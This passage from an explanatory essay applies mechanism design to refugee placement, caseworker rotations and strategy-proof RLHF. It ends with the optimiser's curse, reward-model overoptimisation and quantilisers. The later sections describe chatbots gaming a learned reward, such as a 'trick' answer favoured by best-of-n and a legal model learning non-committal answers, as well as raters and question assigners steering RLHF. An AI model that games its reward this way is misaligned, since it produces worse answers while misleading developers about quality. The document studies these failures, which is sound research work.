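An efficient outcome can still be unfair, because earlier families' choices can limit which cities the minimum allows later families to take. In an example from Acharya and colleagues, the minimum is 0.45 and three cities have one place each. Family 1 ranks them A > B > C, and family 2 ranks them A > C > B. For each family, the predictions are 0.1 in its first choice, 0.5 in its second and 0.9 in its third. Whichever family goes first takes A, and the other must take its last choice to meet the minimum. Giving both families their second choice would also meet the minimum, but neither order produces that outcome.

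Adding a minimum to Top Trading Cycles is harder. Suppose the government starts from the placement with the highest predicted employment and allows swaps until one would push the average below the minimum. Family 1 holds A and ranks the cities B > C > A. Families 2 and 3 hold B and C, and both want A most. Families 1 and 2 try to swap, but this would push the average below the minimum, so the procedure stops and family 1 stays in its last choice. If family 1 had falsely ranked C first, it would have swapped with family 3, which meets the minimum, and received its second choice. Acharya and colleagues found no straightforward way to fix this.

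### What the government must settle beforehand

In simulations with 100 random orders of choice, the share of families who got one of their top three locations was 5 to 18 percentage points higher under the best order than under the worst. But the government can't collect the rankings first and use them to pick the best order, because families could then influence their own position by lying about their preferences.

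One safe alternative is to let families choose first if their predicted employment is similar everywhere. Their choices lower the average only slightly, whereas a badly placed family with widely varying predictions can lower it most of the way to the minimum. In the two-city example, family 2 would choose first and take A, and the average would be 0.55 under any feasible minimum. Acharya and colleagues found that this order captured a substantial share of the possible gain, but they warn that it might systematically favour people from particular backgrounds.

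One suggestion is that a government review the projected results for a range of minimums before choosing one. If the projections use the families' actual reports, this can reward lying. Suppose a family's predicted employment rates are 0.2 in city A, 0.4 in B and 0.6 in C, and the government picks the highest minimum that still gives the family one of its top two cities. If the family honestly reports B > C > A, the government sets the minimum at 0.6 and the family gets C. If the family falsely ranks C last, the government has to set the minimum at 0.4, and the family gets B, its true first choice. The government could avoid this by using an earlier year's data to choose the minimum.

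### Families that don't rank every city

Many refugees know little about most of the cities on offer, so the rule lets a family leave its least-liked cities unranked and treats them as equally bad. If none of the cities a family ranked passes the tests, the government puts the family on hold. After everyone else has chosen, the government assigns the families on hold to cities so that their total predicted employment is as high as possible.

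The guarantee of honesty assumes that a family is indifferent among the cities it leaves unranked. Acharya and colleagues note that the guarantee may fail if families have preferences among those cities but report indifference because they lack information. The model then chooses for such a family and may place it in a city it would have ranked last had it known more.

Short forms can give even well-informed families a reason not to list their first choice. Suppose a family ranks three cities A > B > C, but the form has room for only one, and A will be full. If the family lists A, it goes on hold and may end up in C. If it lists B, which is still on its menu, it gets B. A longer form reduces this problem, and a form with room for every city removes it.

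### A planner who alters the predictions

None of this gives the government a reason to report the predictions honestly. In the two-city example with a minimum of 0.30, family 1 is entitled to A. If the government lowers family 1's prediction for A from 0.2 to 0.1, the average with family 1 in A falls to 0.25, which is below the minimum, so the family has to go to B. Lowering family 2's prediction for B from 0.4 to 0.3 has the same effect, so a false prediction about one family can change where another family is placed. Either way, the government gets the placement that a minimum of 0.55 would produce, while publicly committed to 0.30.

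With a single family, the rule is a shortlist of the cities whose predicted employment rates reach the minimum. If there are at least three cities and the government can tailor the predictions to get the outcome it wants, the predictions work as a vote and the dictatorship result applies again.

Families may also be able to influence the predictions, as the doctor could by exaggerating a patient's pain. With a minimum of 0.35, family 1 would get A if it could raise its prediction there from 0.2 to 0.3, perhaps by claiming a qualification that only employers in A value.

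### Refugees and kindergarteners

Acharya and colleagues tried the rule on data about refugees in the United States and kindergarteners in Tennessee. The refugee data came from a resettlement agency that had placed 33,782 working-age refugees in about 40 locations between 2011 and 2016. The researchers trained a model to predict employment 90 days after arrival, then used the rule to reassign 561 families who arrived in the third quarter of 2016.

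Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from whether earlier refugees had moved away within 90 days. A second model predicted how likely each family was to leave each location, and the researchers ranked the locations for each family, starting with the one it was least likely to leave. For the Tennessee data, they predicted test scores for 1,000 children at 33 schools and inferred preferences from transfers to other schools. In both cases, they kept only the top ten locations or schools in each ranking.

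| | Actual placement | Minimum too low to matter | Highest feasible minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees: average employment | 34% | 41% | 52% |
| Refugees: families in a top-three location | – | 25% | 15% |
| Children: average test score | 1490 | 1502 | 1519 |
| Children: pupils in a top-three school | – | 42% | 10% |

The figures for actual placement are observed results, and the other employment rates and test scores are predictions. For the refugees, the first gains in employment reduced the number of top-three placements relatively little, and the reduction grew as the minimum rose.

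Much of the gain to 41 per cent came from the model rather than from free choice. The simulated families ranked only ten locations, and the model placed those who couldn't get any of them. When the researchers used complete rankings, predicted employment under free choice was 36 per cent, barely above what the agency had achieved.

The trade-off was steep partly because the inferred preferences were almost uncorrelated with employment prospects, with an average correlation of 0.03. Acharya and colleagues suggest showing families their predictions before they rank the locations, which might bring their preferences closer to the predictions. But a government that wanted to steer families would then have another reason to distort the predictions.

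Moving is also expensive, so some families may have stayed in places they disliked. When the researchers tried to correct for the cost of moving, fewer families got a top-three location at every minimum employment rate. The simulation also assumed honest rankings, so it shows what the rule might achieve with them but doesn't test whether real families would rank locations honestly.

The predicted gains may also be too optimistic. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee data in which no placement could change average employment, but evaluations based on a model's own predictions still showed gains. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) rechecked earlier US projections with methods less prone to this error and found gains of similar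 size, though often with wide margins of error.

### Placement in practice

Governments and resettlement agencies have piloted outcome-based placement in Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada, according to *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested an early version of a tool called GeoMatch in Switzerland, in what they believe is the first trial of its kind. *GeoMatch* (Global Compact on Refugees) reports that a US agency, the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, has used the tool since 2023.

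Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly divided refugee cases, each an individual or a family, into two groups. GeoMatch recommended a canton for each case in one group, while a computer drew cantons at random for the other, which approximated the usual procedure. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton and set of nationalities, so GeoMatch couldn't raise employment simply by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

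The analysis covered 2,000 cases. Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3 per cent of the months in their first three years, and GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). The effect grew over time. After three years, at least one person was working in 47.7 per cent of comparison cases, and GeoMatch raised this by 5.2 percentage points.

Cases placed in 2022 and 2023 had a gain of 3.9 points in months worked, but the researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021. They attribute the difference to the pandemic, which made the model's training data a poor guide to the labour market. This explanation is plausible, but they hadn't specified the comparison in advance.

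Overall, months worked rose by about 10 per cent. The US simulation predicted a much larger rise in employment, 53 per cent, at the highest minimum predicted employment rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Swiss quotas left GeoMatch little room to choose placements and the Swiss records lacked data on education, work history and language skills.

Placement officers had the final say, but they didn't know which recommendations came from GeoMatch. They followed 96.5 per cent of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3 per cent of the random ones. So their power to reject recommendations had little effect on placements, and they didn't use it more often against the random ones. This is not very surprising, because the authority normally assigns refugees to cantons using its records, without meeting them.

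The Swiss authority doesn't consider refugees' preferences either, apart from narrow exceptions such as close family ties. So although the trial is good evidence that predictions can improve placement, it didn't test a rule that combines predictions with families' preferences. By 2020, the Dutch government had begun recording families' location preferences in interviews, though not as rankings. Hainmueller, who co-led the Swiss trial, reviewed 181 publications in *Policies for Refugee Integration* (2026) and counted better placement among the policies that the available cost evidence favours.

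### A minimum for the workers instead

The refugee rule keeps the average predicted employment rate at or above the government's minimum, but it does not guarantee any family better than its last choice. In *Reforming Rotations*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that no worker will be worse off than before, then use the evaluation to improve results as far as that guarantee allows. A 2024 version of the paper was titled *Mechanism Reform*.

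The workers are child-protection investigators in Michigan, who decide whether to recommend foster care for a child. Offices assign cases by rotation, so over time every investigator gets a similar mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. But investigators differ in how well they handle each type and in how burdensome they find it. In a survey, they were willing to take on about 3.6 low-risk cases, on average, to avoid one high-risk case, though individuals varied widely.

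The mechanism starts from each investigator's share under rotation and lets her trade cases at exchange rates set for her. Suppose an investigator would get 10 high-risk and 30 low-risk cases under rotation. She may give up high-risk cases by taking on five low-risk cases for each, or take extra high-risk cases and drop three low-risk cases for each. She gives some up if one high-risk case is as much work for her as seven low-risk ones, and takes more if it is only as much work as two. If it is as much work as four, neither trade helps her and she keeps her original share.

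The agency uses its estimates of performance to set the rates at which investigators can trade cases, so an investigator who is good at high-risk cases gets better terms for taking more of them. The agency may limit how many cases she trades, because someone has to handle every case. She still has no reason to lie, since trading in the direction she prefers makes her better off and trading the other way makes her worse off. When cases arrive one at a time, both this property and the guarantee hold only approximately, but the approximation improves as cases accumulate.

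The guarantee also limits how much a dishonest agency could harm its staff. False performance estimates would change the prices, but an investigator could still keep her old share. The guarantee doesn't protect the children, because false estimates could send cases to investigators who handle them badly.

Baron and colleagues tested the mechanism in simulations based on 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators. In their main simulation, it reduced unnecessary foster placements by 14 per cent, and fewer children were left at home and then maltreated. About 26 per cent of investigators were at least 10 per cent better off. A simpler mechanism, which ignored preferences and only kept each investigator's number of cases fixed, produced better results for children but left 27 per cent of investigators at least 10 per cent worse off. The agency might soon lose that advantage if those investigators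 quit, and turnover is already high.

Investigators might try to improve their terms by deliberately doing worse work. Baron and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, this would usually backfire for an investigator who reports her preferences truthfully, because a slightly worse record on the cases she specialises in brings worse terms. They don't rule out that an investigator could gain by both misreporting her preferences and doing poor work, although she would first have to accept a mix of cases she likes less.

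## Training an AI system on ratings from people who disagree

The systems in the earlier cases learned from records, such as whether a refugee found work. No record shows whether a chatbot's answer was tactful or too long, so developers ask people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters say which of two possible answers they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then adjusts the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. The result is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. When raters disagree, the scores are a compromise between them. The evaluation then consists of the raters' own preferences, and each rater is an operator whose favourite answer may lose because of what the others reported.

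*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to steer the policy. In its model, answers have features such as accuracy and length. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and an answer's value to that rater is the weighted sum of its features. The best policy maximizes *welfare*, the average value across all k raters.

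The developer infers raters' weights from their comparisons, assuming that people choose more consistently when they care more. If one answer is worth 1 more than another to a rater, the rater is assumed to pick it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 10 more, practically every time. So a rater can exaggerate a weight by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would.

### How one rater can take over

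Suppose eleven people rate answers. Each gives a weight of 1 to one feature and 0 to all others, including length. Ten of them care about accuracy, and the eleventh cares about whether the answer mentions a certain brand.

| | Accuracy | Brand | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, A is worth 9 in total and B is worth 0.1, so a method that maximises welfare picks A. If the eleventh rater instead lies by always picking the longer answer, they appear to give length a weight of 10, so B seems to be worth 10 and wins. The true total falls from 9 to 0.1, while the rater who lied gains only 0.1.

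Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the welfare. The strategy works only if the method accepts weights much larger than those of the honest raters, so a tight cap on weights would help. But a rater can also gain from smaller lies. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest ratings, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. Almost the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to make the worst-off rater as happy as possible, because a rater can pretend to be the worst off.

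### What strategy-proofness costs

The paper's main theorem is that, with k raters, every strategy-proof method has cases where its welfare falls short of the best policy's by at least (k−1)/k, on a scale where the best policy achieves about 1. Such a method therefore can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best welfare, however many comparisons the raters make.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. It uses one question with at least four possible answers and gives each answer its own feature, so that raters can value the answers in any way. Each voter is replaced by a rater who values the voter's first choice at 1, the second at just under 1, and the rest at just above 0 or at 0, in the order the voter ranks them. The training method picks one answer for every combination of rankings, which makes it a voting rule. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter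 can gain by lying under the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either the rule is a dictatorship or at most two answers can win.

Both possibilities can turn out badly.

- If rater 1 is a dictator, suppose that rater 1 ranks A first and B second, while all the others rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth 1 to rater 1 and nothing to anyone else, so its average value is 1/k. B is worth almost 1 on average. The shortfall is about 1 − 1/k, or (k−1)/k.
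- If only A and B can win, suppose that everyone ranks C first and D second. The method picks something worth almost nothing, although C is worth 1 to every rater. The shortfall is close to 1.

| Number of raters (k) | Worst-case shortfall, at least | Guaranteed share of the best welfare, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all of it |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

With a single rater the bound is zero, because a dictatorship gives the only rater what they want. So the bound doesn't limit a rule for one operator and one system with a fixed evaluation, where only the operator can lie. If the system's owner can adjust the evaluation, and the owner's wishes count towards welfare as much as the operator's, there are effectively two raters and the bound is one half.

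These figures describe the worst case. A dictatorship loses no welfare when the raters agree. If each of the k raters values their favourite answer at 1 and no answer below 0, a dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to methods that use chance, but this part of their proof has a gap. It relies on Gibbard's result on such methods but treats every rule that depends on only one ballot as a dictatorship. This leaves out, for example, a rule that picks one rater at random and tosses a coin between that rater's top two answers, which is also strategy-proof. In the proof's example, the raters have different favourites but share a second choice. The coin-tossing rule picks that shared answer half the time, so it achieves more than half of the best possible welfare. But it does badly if each rater ranks two favourites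 of their own above the shared answer. The bound may therefore still hold when there are very many possible answers, as there are for a chatbot.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by adapting the median rule for single-peaked preferences. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. They call the method "pessimistic" because it judges each policy by its worst result across every set of medians within the margins of error, then picks the policy whose worst result is best.

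In the example with eleven raters, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for both brand and length. The eleventh rater's claim to love length makes no difference, since the other ten raters all give length a weight of 0.

But medians alone don't prevent lying, because each answer is a bundle of features. Suppose a chatbot must choose between an accurate answer with no warmth and an equally warm answer with no accuracy, and three raters have these weights:

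| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The warm answer wins under the median weights, but rater 1 prefers the accurate one. Rater 1 can claim a weight of 4 for accuracy, which raises the median weight for accuracy to 4 and makes the accurate answer win.

Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such cases by restricting the available policies. They assume the system can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range, independently of the others. The method then sets a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, and reporting the wrong sign can only push the feature in the direction the rater dislikes. In effect, the raters hold a separate majority vote on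 each feature. Each vote has only two possible outcomes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to it.

This is a strong assumption, because an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible. The proof of the bound depended on this kind of conflict, since choosing one answer in the proof meant giving up all the others.

Even with the assumption, the method is only approximately strategy-proof. A rater who slightly likes a feature may seem to dislike it after a few unlucky comparisons, so the rater may have a reason to exaggerate. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to κ√(d/n). Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is large if the developer can learn little from those comparisons about some of the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. Exaggerating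 to guard against unlucky comparisons doesn't weaken the method's welfare guarantee, because it makes the developer less likely to misjudge whether a rater likes or dislikes a feature.

That guarantee has two error terms. The first comes from the difference between the median and the average, and is proportional to √(d/k). The second comes from errors in the estimated weights. It is proportional to k√(d/n) times a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. With ten times as many raters, each rater would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

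But the √(d/k) term is too optimistic. It relies on a claim that the median weight approaches the average as more raters join. That holds if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 70 per cent of raters mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −1, and 30 per cent love them, with a weight of 4. The average weight is 0.5, so the best policy includes jokes. The median is −1, so the method removes them, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't change that.

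### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave aside the difficulty of estimating preferences and ask how a developer should combine them. The systems they consider choose between two options at a time, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, so the developer can hold a separate vote on each pair. The procedure is strategy-proof if a vote for an option never makes that option less likely to win and the strength of a rater's preference doesn't count.

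This allows majority voting as well as a random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one rater at random and follows their choices. Gibbard's result on voting methods that use chance would be much more restrictive if raters could have any preferences over the whole pattern of decisions. But in this model, a rater's value for the whole pattern is the sum of the values of the individual decisions, so nobody has a reason to vote against their own preference on one decision to get their way on another.

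The paper also gives a new account of ordinary RLHF, in which the developer pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. If the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, it affects each rater's welfare as if it answered each question by picking one of that question's raters at random and copying their choice. This is strategy-proof if raters always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference.

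If raters choose more consistently when they care more, as in the model with weights, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly pick the shorter answer 73 per cent of the time does better by picking it every time. This lie is fairly mild, though. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the outcome approaches the strategy-proof one that results when raters always choose the option they prefer.

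The rater who liked one brand did far more damage because the method in that example always picked the answer with the highest total. In the pooled model, a rater controls only their own share of the draws. If a developer pushes a chatbot hard towards the highest-scoring answers, instead of training it to reproduce how often raters chose each option, the result would be closer to the brand example.

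Each rater's influence also depends on which questions the developer gives them, and strategy-proofness for the raters does not prevent the developer from exploiting this. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that whoever assigns raters to questions can steer the system even if every rater is honest. They used raters' past judgements to decide who assessed which chatbot answers, without changing anyone's workload or the demographic quotas. In simulations with real safety ratings, this raised the share of answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one design and by 5 to 9 points in three others, although one of the smaller rises could have been due to chance.

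Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship loses almost all of the achievable welfare. This can happen when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, as with the jokes. To see how much it loses in less extreme cases, they estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices, gave everyone an equal chance of being the dictator, and compared the result with the policy that maximises welfare.

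| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more. For chatbot answers, with 2,387 raters, getting honest reports meant giving up a quarter of the welfare, which is a substantial loss but far from the worst case. Welfare here means the improvement over tossing a coin between the two options, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the 1/k bound. The comparison also treats the estimated preferences as true, and it makes the welfare-maximising policy look better than it should, because that policy would have to rely on the same reports while giving people a reason to distort them.

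A developer might maximise welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a set minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this, and in their data it protected people whom the other methods harmed. But they don't show that it is strategy-proof, and a fixed minimum can let raters gain by lying. If the method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, a rater can get it by overstating how much a decision hurts them.

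### Whether raters really lie

There seems to be no direct test of whether RLHF raters misreport strategically. The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which some players believed their choices would train an AI. These players insisted on a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. According to a Washington University summary, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the change persisted after the players learned their choices no longer trained anything.

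*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments in which this depended on whether people paid attention. Participants who read how their choices would train the AI rejected more unfair offers. Most participants chose not to read the information, and those who agreed to the training without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training.

So some people will pay to influence what an AI learns, which is the motive the theory assumes. It is less clear whether they were misreporting, since rejecting a low offer may be a sincere vote for a fairer AI. A rater who is one of thousands and knows little about the training also has much less reason to plan a lie than a rater in a two-person example. An organised group, or a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products, would have more reason to lie.

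Raters' answers can also be unreliable when they aren't answering strategically. The conclusion of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which raters failed to notice that someone had swapped their stated preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts on whether content was harmful. A strategy-proof method gives people no reason to hide their preferences, but it can't help if they have no settled preference to report.

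## Assignments that maximise an imperfect prediction

Even if every caseworker, family and rater is honest, the system's evaluation will still contain errors, and a system that always picks the highest-scoring option will pick some options because of those errors. Refugee placement has this problem when the required minimum for predicted outcomes is set as high as feasible, because the predictions then decide where everyone goes. Theorems about incentives don't cover this problem, since it arises without any misreporting.

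### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a model predicts a refugee's chance of finding work in each of ten cities. The true chance is 50 per cent in all of them, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Because the true chances are equal, the city with the highest prediction is the one with the highest error. That prediction is on average 15.4 points too high, so a government that assigns the refugee to that city would expect a chance of about 65 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent.

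Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It grows with the number of options:

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 30 | 20.4 points |
| 100 | 25.1 points |

Averaging over many people doesn't remove the overestimate. If 1,000 refugees each go to the city with their highest prediction, the average prediction is still 15.4 points too high, because the model selected every placement in the same way. This kind of selection produced the false gains that Bastani and colleagues found in simulated refugee data.

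The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced 10 points apart, and the same errors as before, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time and is 5.4 points too high on average. With 30-point spacing, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.7 points. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. Their original simulation gave an overestimate less than half as large in the 10-point case.

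If all the predictions are equally accurate and the government knows nothing else about the cities, the city with the highest prediction is still the best choice, even if the result is disappointing. The real losses come when some predictions are less accurate than others.

Suppose a hospital knows from long experience that treatment A is worth exactly 60 points. Treatment B is new and really worth 50, but the program's estimate of it has a standard error of 20. The program picks B whenever its estimate is above 60, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. In those cases the estimate averages about 73, so the hospital expects to gain an average of about 13 points but loses 10.

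More options make this worse. With ten new treatments like B, at least one is predicted to do better than A more than 97 per cent of the time, so the program would almost always override a doctor who rightly prefers A. A shortlist doesn't solve the problem either, because A is missing from the program's top three about 64 per cent of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before comparing them, using Bayes' rule. If both the errors and the true values of such treatments follow normal curves, the adjustment pulls each estimate towards the average true value. The share of the original gap that remains is

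variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

Suppose new treatments are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The share for B is then 100/(100 + 400), or one fifth, so an estimate of 73 becomes 54.6 and A wins. B now needs an estimate above 100 to beat A, which happens only 0.6 per cent of the time.

However, the adjustment also makes a good new treatment less likely to be chosen. If B were really worth 80, the program would pick it 16 per cent of the time with the adjustment and 84 per cent without it. That is reasonable if such treatments are rare, but the hospital has to know how rare they are. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the method, objected that it is often unclear what to assume about the true values. A hospital with records of many earlier new treatments could estimate how much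 their values vary, but for a new kind of treatment it would have to guess.

### Over-optimising a learned score

A chatbot has far more possible answers than a refugee has possible cities, and its developer may train it to maximise the score from a reward model, which is learned from raters' comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of optimising more strongly for that score. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then optimised a chatbot against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

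The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method, the gain in the gold score was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n sampling equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then held up in a test with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores.

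The optimiser's curse explains only part of this. If the score were the true value plus independent normal noise, the true value would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score, and Gao and colleagues show that this fraction is the one in the Bayesian adjustment. Harder optimisation would then produce a smaller gain than the score predicted, but it would never lower the true value. The gold score fell, so the errors must have been of a different kind.

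*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a question, and each answer's score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
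| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks reliable in ordinary use, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the trick answer is rare. Best-of-n sampling makes the trick answer more common:

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of the trick answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
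| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. After that, more selection raises the score only by choosing the trick answer more often, and quality falls below what the chatbot achieved with no selection. A developer who sees only the average score would have no reason to stop, because that score keeps rising.

More recent measurements connect the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new questions, with up to 8,192 candidate answers each.

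They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model, in which the true quality of answers follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question. Part of the limit depends on data because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. A system can therefore do no better than find the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The same calculation gave the overestimates for the ten cities, except that those draws were pure error.

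The limit rises slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a tighter cap wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimisation. In their experiments, the best achievable gold score followed the square root of log M closely, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. They haven't yet tested this with human raters.

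A reward can also fail in a way that more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't fix. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of models trained on legal questions, used a score that rewarded surface features of answers and didn't penalise non-committal ones. On 84 tasks held back from training, the score rose but correctness did not, because the model had learned to give non-committal answers, which were the best way to maximise the score.

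### Choosing at random from the top

One response is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called a *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The rule starts from a trusted distribution of choices, such as the placements experienced officers would make, each weighted by how likely they would be to make it. The system ranks these placements by its evaluation and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the officers, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring placement they might ever make.

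The rule limits harm that the evaluation misses. When the system keeps only the top fraction q, it scales up the probabilities of the remaining placements by 1/q so that they again add up to one. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose one in 1,000 of the officers' placements does serious harm, perhaps by sending a patient far from the only suitable clinic. If the system picks from the top 10 per cent, at most one in 100 placements does such harm. With the top 1 per cent, the limit is one in ten, and with the top 0.1 per cent, every placement could do such harm.

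In the example with three answers, a quantiliser that uses the top half gives the trick answer 4 per cent of the time and the good answer otherwise. Its average quality is 0.88, better than best-of-n sampling achieves for any n. Using only the top 10 per cent raises the trick answer's share to 20 per cent and lowers the average quality to 0.80. In both cases the trick answer's share is exactly 1/q times its original 2 per cent, where q is the fraction kept, so the limit can't be any tighter.

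Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An answer can be selected only if the chatbot draws it, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw. But Taylor proved that, for any given cap on this factor, a quantiliser achieves the highest expected score.

According to Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee requires that a choice's true value equal its score minus a hidden loss that is never negative, and that this loss average at most k over the trusted distribution. The quantiliser's average true value is then at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the scores of the officers' placements are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and k is 1.

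| Fraction used (q) | Average score | Largest possible hidden loss (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 2 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 10 | 57.5 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 100 | −23.3 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.2. If k were 10, no q would guarantee more than about 41, barely better than the 40 from imitation. So the less people can be trusted to avoid the hidden harm themselves, the less a quantiliser can safely improve on them.

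The assumption that the score never underestimates a choice also matters. Suppose half the officers' placements have hidden benefits of 100 points and the other half have hidden losses of 100. The average hidden loss is zero, so the officers look safe, but the top half of placements by score might all be harmful. Carey shows that when hidden benefits can be large, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee than anything in between, and that only pure imitation has any guarantee if hidden losses are also unlimited.

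The bound also weakens when harm takes several steps. If damage requires three particular choices in a row, and the system quantilises each with q = 0.1, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as it was among the officers. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over plans, which is harder to obtain.

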